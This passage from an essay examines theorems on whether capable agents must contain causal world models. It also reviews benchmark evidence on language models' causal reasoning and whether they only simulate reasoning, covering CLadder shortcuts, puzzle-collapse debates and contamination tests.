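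The theorem says that such an agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a transition happens 90% of the time and the agent's failure rate is 0.1, the error in the estimate is at most 0.045 when the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.022 at depth 401. Handling longer goals can make up for a higher failure rate. With a failure rate of 0.9, the error is still at most 0.042 if the agent can handle goals of depth 1,001.

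The method is again a kind of bet. Suppose that pulling a lever lights a lamp 90% of the time. We give the agent a choice of two goals: press a red button and then see the lamp light at most k times in 100 pulls, or press a blue button and then see it light more than k times. A perfect agent presses blue for every k up to 89 and red from 90 onwards, so we can infer the 90% from the value of k at which it switches.

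An agent whose goals concern only the next state doesn't need this knowledge. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can infer anything about the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only at one-step goals. They also tested agents that broke the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals at every goal length tested, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

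But a model of what happens after each action can leave out some causal relationships. Suppose the environment includes both the air pressure and a barometer reading, and none of the agent's actions affects either. The agent can plan perfectly by predicting the two together, without knowing which affects the other. If someone then sets the barometer needle by hand, the agent can't predict whether the pressure will change. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. Success at many different tasks in a stable environment is therefore weaker evidence of causal knowledge than success in new environments.

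### Random choices and hidden states

These proofs assume that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions. For agents that choose at random, the result still holds if the failure rate is below one half. This restriction makes sense because an agent that tosses a coin between the red and blue buttons always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about the lamp. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, each a choice between two sequences. With these goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n (more exactly, log n / n) instead of 1/√n.

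Cifuentes's extension to hidden states is less convincing, and he calls it counterintuitive himself. It applies even to an agent that cannot tell any states apart. Because the goals refer to the true states and set no time limit, the agent can reach them by wandering at random, without noticing that it has done so. It only needs to know which goal is more likely to succeed. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes suspects that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

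In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) deals with hidden states by asking what the agent must be able to predict about its future observations. He also measures average performance instead of the worst case, so the agent may do badly on some tasks. His argument starts with an agent that can bet for or against an event with an 80% chance of happening. Betting on the less likely outcome lowers its success rate from 80% to 20%, a loss of three quarters of the best achievable rate. If the agent's average regret, measured as a fraction of that best rate, is 0.05, it makes the wrong bet at most 6.7% of the time. When the chance is near 50%, wrong bets barely increase regret, so low regret is little evidence that the agent bets correctly.

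An agent with low average regret must therefore remember whatever affects its confident predictions. If two histories end in the same observation but require opposite bets, an agent that has forgotten the difference will lose on at least one of them. However, Nayebi proves that such yes-or-no bets don't generally reveal the probabilities themselves. To find those, the tester has to offer each bet against a range of alternatives with known odds, much as the two machines were compared with the 0.7 for declining.

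He also shows that the results reach only the second level of Pearl's ladder. Even knowing exactly what each action would do is generally not enough to answer counterfactual questions, as with the untreated woman at the hospital. The ability to choose well when conditions change is therefore no reason to think that a superintelligence needs the third level, though there may be other reasons.

The results also depend on the tasks, because an agent does not need to represent distinctions that its tasks never test. Low regret on programming problems therefore does not show whether a system has a causal model of the liver.

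### Agents that know their world in pieces

Real systems are good at some things and bad at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that this is unavoidable for agents whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal. Unless such an agent is perfect, no failure rate below 1 can be guaranteed for goals of every depth. The intuition is that small shortfalls multiply, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible at each of 100 independent steps will do only 37% as well as possible at the whole. The proof doesn't apply to agents that also take their past into account, or to the 2025 theorem, which fixes a maximum depth in advance.

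Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose best success rate depends on that transition alone. If the agent does well on them, its choices give a tighter estimate of the transition's probability than the 2025 bound does, even if the agent does badly elsewhere. For the 90% transition, with a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.017, compared with 0.045 under the 2025 bound. However, their algorithm needs the true probability as an input to check the agent against, so testers can use it to confirm that an agent knows something they already know, but not to verify a discovery.

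This version of the result is the most useful one for today's systems because it replaces the question of whether a model understands causes with smaller questions about which causes it has learned correctly.

### What follows for superintelligence

If superintelligence includes coping with changed conditions, the theorems imply that a superintelligent system must have causal information about the things that matter to its goals, whatever its design or training. This supports the first premise of the argument, and Richens and Everitt call causal world models "a necessary ingredient for robust and general AI".

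One of the two ways around this requirement is to stay where conditions are stable. Richens and Everitt cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures accurately, although researchers found that it had not improved their understanding of the underlying biochemistry. A system could be superhuman at many tasks like this without being robust to change. But it probably couldn't be superhuman in nearly every field, since running a company or treating a new disease means dealing with conditions nobody has met before.

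An agent can also cope with change by relearning after each one. The theorems concern agents that must choose well immediately, without experimenting. A doctor who can run a trial in the new ward doesn't need to know beforehand what it will show, but the doctor still ends up learning the causal information, and the trial takes time. Where mistakes do serious harm or experiments are slow, a system that has to relearn everything will do worse than one that already has this information.

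The theorems don't support the second premise, that systems trained the way today's are cannot acquire causal understanding. They apply regardless of training, so they can't show that any particular kind of training fails. If a language model coped well with a wide range of shifts, the theorems would imply that it had learned a good deal about causes. Tests can therefore support or refute the claim that current models lack a causal model.

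Such a test is informative only if the shift changes the best choice, because otherwise a system that ignores the shift will pass. Success under a few shifts shows knowledge of only a few causes. An agent that fails may still have learned a good model of the world but made errors in planning, as Richens and colleagues point out.

### Whether recoverable information is understanding

The theorems here do not prove that the agent understands anything. Suppose an agent on machine A follows the rule "bet if q is above 0.778". Its choices are perfect, and an observer can calculate the 0.9 from them, but the agent itself may store only the threshold. If declining now pays 0.6 instead of 0.7, the right threshold becomes 0.667. An agent that had stored the 0.9 could work this out, while one that had stored only the rule would keep using 0.778. Under the third theorem, the information is enough to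 choose well under any payoff, but the theorem does not establish that the agent can use it that way.

Richens and colleagues concede that they prove the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and that they can't make "deeper epistemological claims" about what it knows. So the theorems don't show that the agent works with an internal causal model. They also don't show that it can discover causes, because someone else might have supplied the rule.

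How much this matters depends on how many rules the agent would need. For one bet on one machine, a stored threshold is enough. But Pearl's point about the number of possible interventions applies here too. With many variables, no system could store a separate rule for each intervention. It would need a compact way to generate the right choices, and a causal model is the obvious candidate. This argument from limited memory is plausible but has not been proved. We can check it for a given system by changing the payoffs or examining its internals.

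Anyone who uses this objection against machines also loses the best support for the first premise, which is the theorems showing that robust agents must have causal information. If having that information does not count as understanding, an agent could be as robust as one likes without understanding causes.

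## Tests with written causal questions and supplied data

The theorems about robust agents imply that researchers can find out what an agent has learned about causes by changing its environment and watching its choices. They can test a language model more easily by describing a system in words and asking what would happen if someone intervened. Researchers have done this since 2023, and the best models now answer most of the questions correctly. It is harder to establish whether the models do so by causal reasoning.

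### Two tests from 2023

A model can say that smoking causes cancer because it has read that claim. To separate reasoning from memory, Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023, a program that generates causal questions and computes the answers. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) lists four parts of each item: a causal graph (a diagram of which variables influence which), a query, an engine that works out the answer, and a template that turns everything into English.

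In CLadder's format, the hospital question would first state that severity affects both treatment and recovery, and that treatment affects recovery. It would then give the share of severe cases and the recovery rates, and ask whether treatment increases the chance of recovery. The engine would apply the adjustment formula and record "yes". Every answer is yes or no, so guessing scores about 50%. The ten question types cover all three levels of Pearl's ladder. Some versions use nonsense words for the variables or contradict common sense, so remembered facts don't help.

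Corr2Cause, another test from the same year, requires the model to judge whether a causal claim follows from a description of which variables correlate and which stop correlating when others are held fixed. The model isn't given the graph. Suppose A and B are unrelated, but each correlates with C. If there are no hidden factors and no effects cancel out, then A and B must both cause C, because any other arrangement of arrows would make A and B correlate as well. If we know only that A and C correlate, as with the displays on the two machines, we can't conclude that either causes the other. Early models did little better than chance on these problems. Models trained on examples did well until the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

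CLadder was also hard for language models at first. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes the benchmark's roughly 10,000 questions as highly challenging for them. GPT-3.5 got 52.2% right and GPT-4 got 62.0%, according to figures from the original paper reproduced in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026). A prompt that led GPT-4 through the reasoning step by step raised its score on the first level of the ladder from 63.0% to 83.4%. The prompt helped much less on interventions, where the score rose from 62.8% to 67.5%, and hardly helped on counterfactuals.

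Emre Kıcıman and colleagues were more optimistic that year in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, describing GPT models as opening "a new frontier for causality". They tested the models on finding causes, on counterfactuals and on the causes of particular events, and the models beat earlier methods on counterfactual questions. But Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, point out that questions in CRASS, a standard counterfactual test, typically involve a single event and what would have happened without it. They think success on such questions is weak evidence that a model can handle long situations in which several events interact. The two groups' findings are compatible, since a model can state many causal facts correctly and still do badly when it has to calculate with unfamiliar numbers.

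### Shortcuts in CLadder

Scores on CLadder have risen steadily since then. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used the program to generate 9,866 new questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 93.5% of them correctly when it could reason first, and 84.4% when it had to answer at once. Because the questions were new, the model is very unlikely to have memorised them. But the researchers argue that the scores are not evidence of causal reasoning, because something much simpler does nearly as well.

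A random forest, a standard statistical classifier that combines many decision trees, got 87% of the questions right without access to the causal graph. It was trained on superficial features of the questions: their length, whether they contained words such as "increase" or "not", and how the first, second and last numbers compared. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the ten question types and for the whole set.

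| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.6 Sol, at once | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8 | 97.4 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Effect on those who were treated | 99.0 | 84.1 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| Correlation | 90.4 | 65.6 | 93.2 | 94.2 |
| Correlation in a selected group | 100.0 | 73.1 | 69.7 | 94.5 |
| Counterfactual with fixed rules | 48.6 | 72.2 | 93.4 | 94.0 |
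| All ten types | 86.8 | 84.4 | 93.5 | 94.7 |

Clarke and colleagues found out why by reading CLadder's code. A model can answer many questions about average effects by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease, even when the question contains seven probabilities. Such a shortcut works in the hospital example because treatment helps both severe and mild cases. Comparing treated with untreated patients in either group gives the right answer, and weighting the groups by severity doesn't change a yes-or-no answer.

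Other shortcuts come from how the program chooses its numbers. In the easy version of the test, each causal influence in a story always points in the same direction, so recognising the story is often enough to answer. The hard version reverses the directions.

The clearest case involves correlations in a selected group. Suppose a college admits applicants who are good at either mathematics or sport. Among its students, the two abilities will tend to correlate negatively, even if neither affects the other. CLadder describes situations like this, states the correlation, and asks whether one variable affects the other. The right answer is always no, or always yes if the question asks whether one does *not* affect the other, so a classifier can answer correctly just by checking for the word "not".

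A language model can pick up patterns like these from the public samples. Clarke and colleagues tested four open models that had probably never seen CLadder. The models all scored between 52% and 64% on the new questions before training, above 80% after training on 2,000 public examples, and above 94% after 16,000. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as fast as one ten times its size. One would expect the larger model to learn faster if they had been learning to reason.

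The researchers can't say whether OpenAI's models trained on CLadder, because the training data are secret. But more than 380 papers have cited CLadder, and copies of its questions are widely available online. Another group noticed that o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, produced answers in CLadder's style without being asked to.

### Questions with essential information removed

Clarke and colleagues next deleted the parts of each question that a causal calculation needs. When they removed the background conditions, the description of the graph, or both, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed the first probability, the second, or all of them, accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance, although the researchers had expected it to drop to 50%.

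They also deleted single words, or parts of words, from questions about overall probabilities and put each version to GPT-5.2 a hundred times. Removing "hard" from "hard-working" in one question made the model almost always wrong, though it otherwise always got that question right. On a nearly identical question with different variables, it was right only 8% of the time even before any deletions. However, GPT-5.2 gets 99% of questions of this type right when it reasons before answering, compared with 75% when it doesn't, so the fragility may mostly affect its immediate answers.

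Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models are most likely exploiting patterns they learned from CLadder data. Their experiments show that a high score on CLadder does not prove causal reasoning. The experiments are less convincing about what the models do, because a model that has to answer yes or no will make the best guess it can. It can guess the arrows from the names of the variables when the graph is missing, and it can use background knowledge of the subject when the numbers are missing.

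Some of the models' results also don't fit the explanation. If GPT-5.6 Sol had learned CLadder's shortcuts, it should do best on correlations in a selected group, where a single word reveals the answer, but it does worst on those, at 70%. On counterfactuals with fixed rules, similar to the firing squad puzzle, the random forest does no better than chance, while GPT-5.6 Sol gets 93% with reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 94.2% on the easy version and 94.5% on the hard one, so it can't have relied only on recognising the story. These models are probably calculating the answers to at least some questions.

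Clarke and colleagues also tested OpenAI models on CounterBench, an independent set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Every model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79.1%. The researchers take this as a sign that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to similar problems. But it would be surprising if GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with or without reasoning, all performed at chance on these questions. The prompt required a one-word answer, so the test is worth repeating with a different prompt before drawing conclusions about the models.

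### Rung collapse

Chang and Geng reached a much lower estimate of models' abilities using the same test. They study what they call rung collapse, in which a model answers a question about an intervention as though it were about an association. At the hospital, this would mean advising against treatment because treated patients recover less often. They gave five models 500 of CLadder's interventional questions:

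| Model | Rung collapse | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 37.7% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 68.9% |

The two columns add up to 100% because Chang and Geng counted every wrong answer as a collapse. Half of the right answers were yes and half were no, so random guessing would give a collapse rate of 50%. GPT-5.4-nano may have been guessing. The figures show that these models often got interventional questions wrong, but not that they confused intervention with association.

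Clarke and colleagues found much higher scores for several reasons. None of the five models Chang and Geng tested was among the most capable of 2026. Their prompt also asked for the answer before the explanation, so the models could not write out a calculation first. In Clarke and colleagues' study, letting GPT-5.2 reason first raised its overall score from 76% to 92%. The same model will also score much lower on a sample with more of the kind of question it often gets wrong. Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 98.5% right on average effects, but only 38% on a small set of questions about whether to compare cases overall or group by group.

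Familiar words help weaker models answer causal questions. *Caliper* (2026) replaced the variable names in CLadder with placeholders and retested five small open models. Their average score on interventional questions fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, close to guessing. GPT-5.5 showed no dependence on familiar words, scoring 94.1% on the version of CLadder with nonsense words and 95.2% on the version that contradicts common sense.

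Collapse is rarer when the question is written as a short story. *CausalT5k* (2026) contains 1,360 cases in which a correlation suggests a causal claim that the evidence doesn't support. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the claim in 17.3% of them and GPT-5.2 in 3.7%. But the right answer is always to reject the claim, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The answers are also debatable. *CausalT5k* counts it as a mistake to say that printing money to cover deficits caused the hyperinflation in Weimar Germany, on the grounds that nobody observed what would have happened under other policies, but that standard would rule out almost every causal explanation in history.

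GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 70% on questions about correlations in a selected group may be the best evidence of rung collapse in a leading model, because a model usually has to treat a correlation as an effect to get these questions wrong. GPT-5.5 gets 94.5% of them right, so the weakness isn't common to all models trained in this way.

### Agents that analyse data

In practice, analysts usually have to estimate the relevant probabilities from data. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gives an agent a story, a table of data, and a computer on which it can write and run programs without Internet access. A generator makes up a causal model, which stays hidden from the agent, and then produces the data and a matching story. In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigating their fields. Soil permeability, which the table doesn't record, affects both whether they irrigate and how fast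 the soil erodes. The agent may have to say which variables an analyst should not adjust for, estimate an effect, or recognise that the data cannot settle the question. In harder versions, several noisy measurements replace an important variable.

The three researchers tested twelve agents on a 100-task exam that resembles real datasets and a harder 200-task exam, running each agent three times. GPT-6 Astra did best on the tasks with a definite right answer, including those where the right answer was to abstain. It passed 96.1% of these on the first exam and 90.4% on the second. The weakest agent, Gemma 4 26B, passed 59.2% and 47.4%. The repeated runs showed that some correct answers were lucky. On the first exam, Kimi K3 passed 82% of these tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 53% all three times.

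All twelve agents could recover the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, but they had more trouble judging what the graph and the data together could establish. The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be determined when it couldn't, usually because the story included a variable like the subsidy. Economists call such a variable an instrument because it affects erosion only by changing how much people irrigate. They use instruments to estimate effects, but estimating the average effect for all fields requires a further assumption that isn't in the graph, such as that irrigation has the same effect on every field. Models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly still abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones.

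The agents were also too sure of their estimates. The ranges they gave should have contained the true effect 95% of the time, but did so less often. In three quarters of the misses, the range was centred on the right value but too narrow. This is the main reason GPT-6 Astra came only fourth overall on the harder exam, behind the open model GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

These results are better evidence of causal competence than a high score on CLadder, because the agents have to produce numbers and decide when to abstain. But CausalDS also comes from a generator, and its code is public, so future models could learn the generator's patterns. Comparing those models with a random forest trained on CausalDS scenes would help detect this.

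### Study design and knowing when to hold back

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 744 peer-reviewed studies of real policies instead of invented stories. The model has to work out how to measure a policy's effect and what assumptions that requires, without being given a causal graph or equations. The researchers report that leading models struggle with this, and that STRIDES, their system of several cooperating agents, did significantly better than the best reasoning models. The task is close to what social scientists do when they plan a study, but there is often more than one good design, so answers are harder to grade than a calculation.

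Real data also contain traps that CLadder leaves out, such as survivorship bias, where the records include only the cases that lasted long enough to be recorded. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2026), by Jin Du and colleagues, tests models on such traps. The models are given the raw data or write code to analyse it. According to Clarke and colleagues, the models' conclusions on this test change with the labels on the variables. Some changes are justified, because a label can reveal which variable came first, but a new label that carries no such information should not change the conclusion.

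Whether a model warns that causal evidence is weak can depend more on how the user phrases the request than on what the model knows. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four leading models on six business scenarios in which two things correlated but the evidence was too weak to show that one caused the other. The models pointed this out in 92% to 100% of their answers when the prompt invited academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when it asked for practical advice about the same figures. Asking them to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" brought the warnings back in 71% to 100% of cases. The models evidently could recognise the problem but mostly didn't mention it when asked for advice. Tests that explicitly ask for causal reasoning will therefore tend to overestimate how carefully a model reasons in ordinary use.

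Chang and Geng found that criticism can help in a similar way. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 53% of its mistakes on the worded cases when they only asked whether it was sure, and 64% when another model, which had not seen the right answers, criticised its causal reasoning. In a check of 50 correct answers, GPT-4 Turbo changed none of them after this criticism.

### Causes that the question leaves out

A system that does well on new questions of these kinds can work out the consequences of causes that someone else has described. This is causal understanding in the first of the three senses, answering causal questions correctly. If the names and numbers are unfamiliar and shortcuts don't explain the score, it is also some evidence of the second sense, having an internal causal model. The premise that systems trained like today's cannot acquire causal understanding is hard to defend for this kind of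 competence, at least for the best models.

But these tests can't show that a model would find a cause nobody has mentioned. CLadder states the whole graph. CausalDS leaves the soil's permeability out of the table but names it in the story, so the agent doesn't have to think of it. InterveneBench comes closer because the model has to propose possible confounders itself, though it may have already read the published studies or similar ones.

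Researchers can test causal discovery fairly by hiding a cause in a simulated world and letting the agent experiment to find it. The agent may succeed in changing the world without finding the cause. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents tried to diagnose and cure diseased organisms in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms to health but scored only 0.55 out of 1 for identifying what was wrong.

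## The claim that models only simulate reasoning

A simple classifier answered most of CLadder's causal questions without seeing the causal graph. Many critics suspect that language models do something similar on all kinds of problems, and say the models only simulate reasoning. This claim can mean at least three things.

The claim that models only simulate reasoning can mean that they reproduce answers from their training data, that they work out answers by methods that fail on problems unlike those in that data, or that what they do isn't reasoning at all, however many answers they get right.

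Researchers can detect when a model is recalling an answer by changing the question so that the remembered answer is wrong. They can find the limits of a model's method by changing the question further or making it longer. But no test score can settle whether a process that gives right answers should be called reasoning.

The first two meanings describe limits on ability, so they bear directly on superintelligence. A system that could only recall answers, or only solve familiar kinds of problems, could not cope with situations nobody has faced before. The third meaning is less clearly relevant to what a system can do.

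### Recalled answers

A simple way to check whether a model is recalling answers is to test it on a newer edition of the same exam. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) compared models from Anthropic and DeepSeek on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The models did worse on the 2025 edition, although the human competitors had done better on it. The researchers suggest that the models may have seen 2024 questions in training, which is called contamination. The human results make this more plausible, because they suggest that the 2025 questions were not harder.

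Another check is to change the details of old questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) started with 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems. It turned each problem into a template and filled it in 50 times with new names and numbers, keeping the solution steps the same. Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical altered set. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

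Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that scores varied a lot between altered sets. Google's small Gemma2-9B model scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Chance could account for much of this variation, which they call concerning. If a model has an 85% chance of getting each question right, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions will typically differ by about 16 points. The variation therefore doesn't show that new names or numbers caused the models' mistakes. The lower average on the altered problems is better evidence of contamination, but the drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study.

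Contamination can inflate a score, sometimes by a lot, but models do more than recall answers. A model that could only recall answers would get nearly all of the altered problems wrong, because the numbers in the answers change too. None of these results comes close to that. Recall also can't explain the new mathematical results that researchers have recently obtained from AI systems.

### Changed rules and irrelevant details

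A harder test changes the rules as well as the details. In base 9, for example, 25 + 36 is 62, not 61. Anyone who understands how carrying works can adapt, but someone who has only practised ordinary sums may fail to. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, compares models on familiar tasks and on versions with changed rules. It covers 11 such tasks and tests models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023).

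The models did substantially worse when the rules changed. GPT-4 usually passed a separate check of whether it understood the new rule, so misunderstanding the instructions can't explain most of its drop. But in most cases the models still did better than chance. They had apparently learned something general about the tasks, along with habits that suited only the usual version.

It's unclear how much of this gap remains. GPT-5.5 did at least as well on the version of CLadder that contradicts common sense as on the whole set, so it evidently didn't fall back on familiar facts whenever a question conflicted with them. Shortcuts may still have helped with some answers.

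Adding irrelevant details to problems lowered scores more than changing the numbers did. In one problem by Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The small model Phi-3-mini's score fell by over 65% on problems like this, and even o1-preview did significantly worse. Most models did no better after seeing eight worked solutions to the same problem without the irrelevant detail.

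Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models turn statements into operations without understanding them. That fairly describes subtracting the small kiwis, but a pupil who has learned that every number in a word problem matters might make the same mistake. The researchers write that they would not expect a pupil with real understanding to be confused by changed names, but they report no results from pupils on any of the altered problems. Without such results, we can't tell how far the mistake separates models from people.

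### Puzzles that grow longer

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* became the best-known version of the claim that models' methods work only on a limited range of problems. It used four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers and restacking blocks.

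The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. On small puzzles, ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones both kinds of model scored close to zero. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 18.2% of its attempts at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks and none with nine. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less before answering, although they were far below their output limit.

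Small errors add up over many moves, so a sharp collapse can occur even when the method still works. The table shows the chance of a perfect solution at two fixed success rates per move.

| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |

But a fixed error rate doesn't fit Apple's results. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. At that rate, the models would solve the five-disk puzzle only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. The error rate must therefore rise with the number of disks. Randomness in how the models choose words doesn't explain the collapse either, since DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed without it.

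Critics objected to the design of the test. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution when six or more pairs share a boat with three seats. Apple included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for failing them. Lawsen, who credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, also argued that models cut their Tower of Hanoi solutions short because the full list of moves would be too long. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he admits he ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

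In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because the collapse came at smaller sizes. Lawsen himself estimates that a full solution for 12 disks would fit within the models' limit, and he concedes that most models failed well before that. A decision to stop early wouldn't explain an illegal move at step 40, but it might explain why the models worked less carefully. Commenters noticed that on large puzzles the models skipped the intermediate positions and went straight to the list of moves.

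*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), a study by an independent team, tested the objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, so that no answer was long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks onwards and often moving back and forth without making progress. Long answers therefore don't fully explain the failures.

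The results for River Crossing were very different. After removing the impossible puzzles, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, which takes nearly 200 crossings. It also had little trouble with three pairs and a two-seat boat, a puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed to solve. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a three-seat boat.

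The four-seat puzzle is easy because one routine solves it at any size. Two pairs cross and one pair returns, repeatedly, so nobody is separated from their agent. With three seats, the player has to split pairs up and plan ahead. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. The result also counts against the idea that length alone makes these models fail, since Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out a simple routine far beyond the point where the models Apple tested had collapsed.

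Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, but the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They argue that this task should have been easier, because the models only had to follow instructions. Critics replied that the models already knew this famous algorithm, so supplying it added nothing. Apple then repeated the test with the checkers puzzle, whose solution is less well known, and again found no improvement. But the algorithm it supplied just tries every legal move and backs up at dead ends. Following it by hand could take more work than thinking the puzzle through, so the lack of improvement doesn't refute the critics.

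The original claim has held up only in part. A slightly newer model solved River Crossing with three pairs, and the failures with six or more pairs were not evidence of a weakness in reasoning. On the Tower of Hanoi, a strong 2025 model still showed the weakness when the test was repeated fairly. A model can avoid it by writing a program, but Apple's researchers reject that solution because they want to measure reasoning, not correct answers. That makes sense for studying what a model can do unaided, but it would be odd to exclude programs when judging what AI systems can achieve, since people also rarely write out 255 moves from memory, and the study doesn't report how many could do it without a mistake.

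### Training on two operations

Outsiders don't know exactly what a commercial model was trained on, so they can't easily tell which problems are far from its training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training their own small models from scratch. The models learned to transform strings of letters and to write down each step. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought.

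Each problem had two steps, and each step was one of two operations. One operation replaces every letter with the letter 13 places further on in the alphabet, so BIRD becomes OVEQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so BIRD becomes IRDB. In one experiment, the training data covered replacing twice, replacing then moving, and moving then replacing. The test was to move twice, which turns BIRD into RDBI.

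The models got every step and every answer right on the combinations from training, but succeeded in 0.01% of cases on the new one, even though they had practised the move operation in both positions. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters. Zhao and colleagues saw similar results after further training two larger existing models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on data like this. They conclude that written reasoning can be a mirage, produced by patterns in the training data rather than by logic.

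This is the clearest evidence that a model can produce flawless steps without having a general method. But it is stronger evidence about narrow training than about language models in general. A network trained on only three combinations can perform perfectly on them by learning each one separately, and nothing in its data favours the general rule. The models learned the new combination quickly once examples of it were added to the training data, at a rate of about 15 in every 100,000.

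More varied training can have the opposite result. It did for Lampinen and colleagues' agent, which had practised adapting to new systems instead of practising three fixed recipes. Commercial models are trained on very varied text and problems, so they are more like Lampinen's agent in this respect, though nobody can say how much more.

Zhao and colleagues back up their interpretation with a theorem. If the training and test problems come from similar distributions, then a model's error on the test can't be much higher than its error in training. They measure the difference between the distributions by the total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound on the test error is roughly

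training error + 2 × distance.

Once the distance reaches one half, the bound is at least 1, so it no longer constrains the error rate. The theorem therefore guarantees success close to the training data, but it doesn't imply failure further away. It also applies to any learner, however it works.

The claim that models succeed only near their training data is hard to test for a similar reason. If "near" means that the training data contained the same combination of steps, the best models clearly go further than that. If it means that the data contained the basic ideas, then almost everything people do is near their training too. The claim can be tested only if its supporters name, in advance, a kind of problem that a model will fail.

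### "What if" questions in 2026

Counterfactual questions are a natural place to look for such problems, because the model has to set aside what really happened. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The model answers a question, changes one of the question's assumptions and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. If 12 pens cost £2 each, the total is £24. At £3 each it would be £36, and back at £2 it should be £24 again. A model passes if its first and third answers agree, whether or not they are correct.

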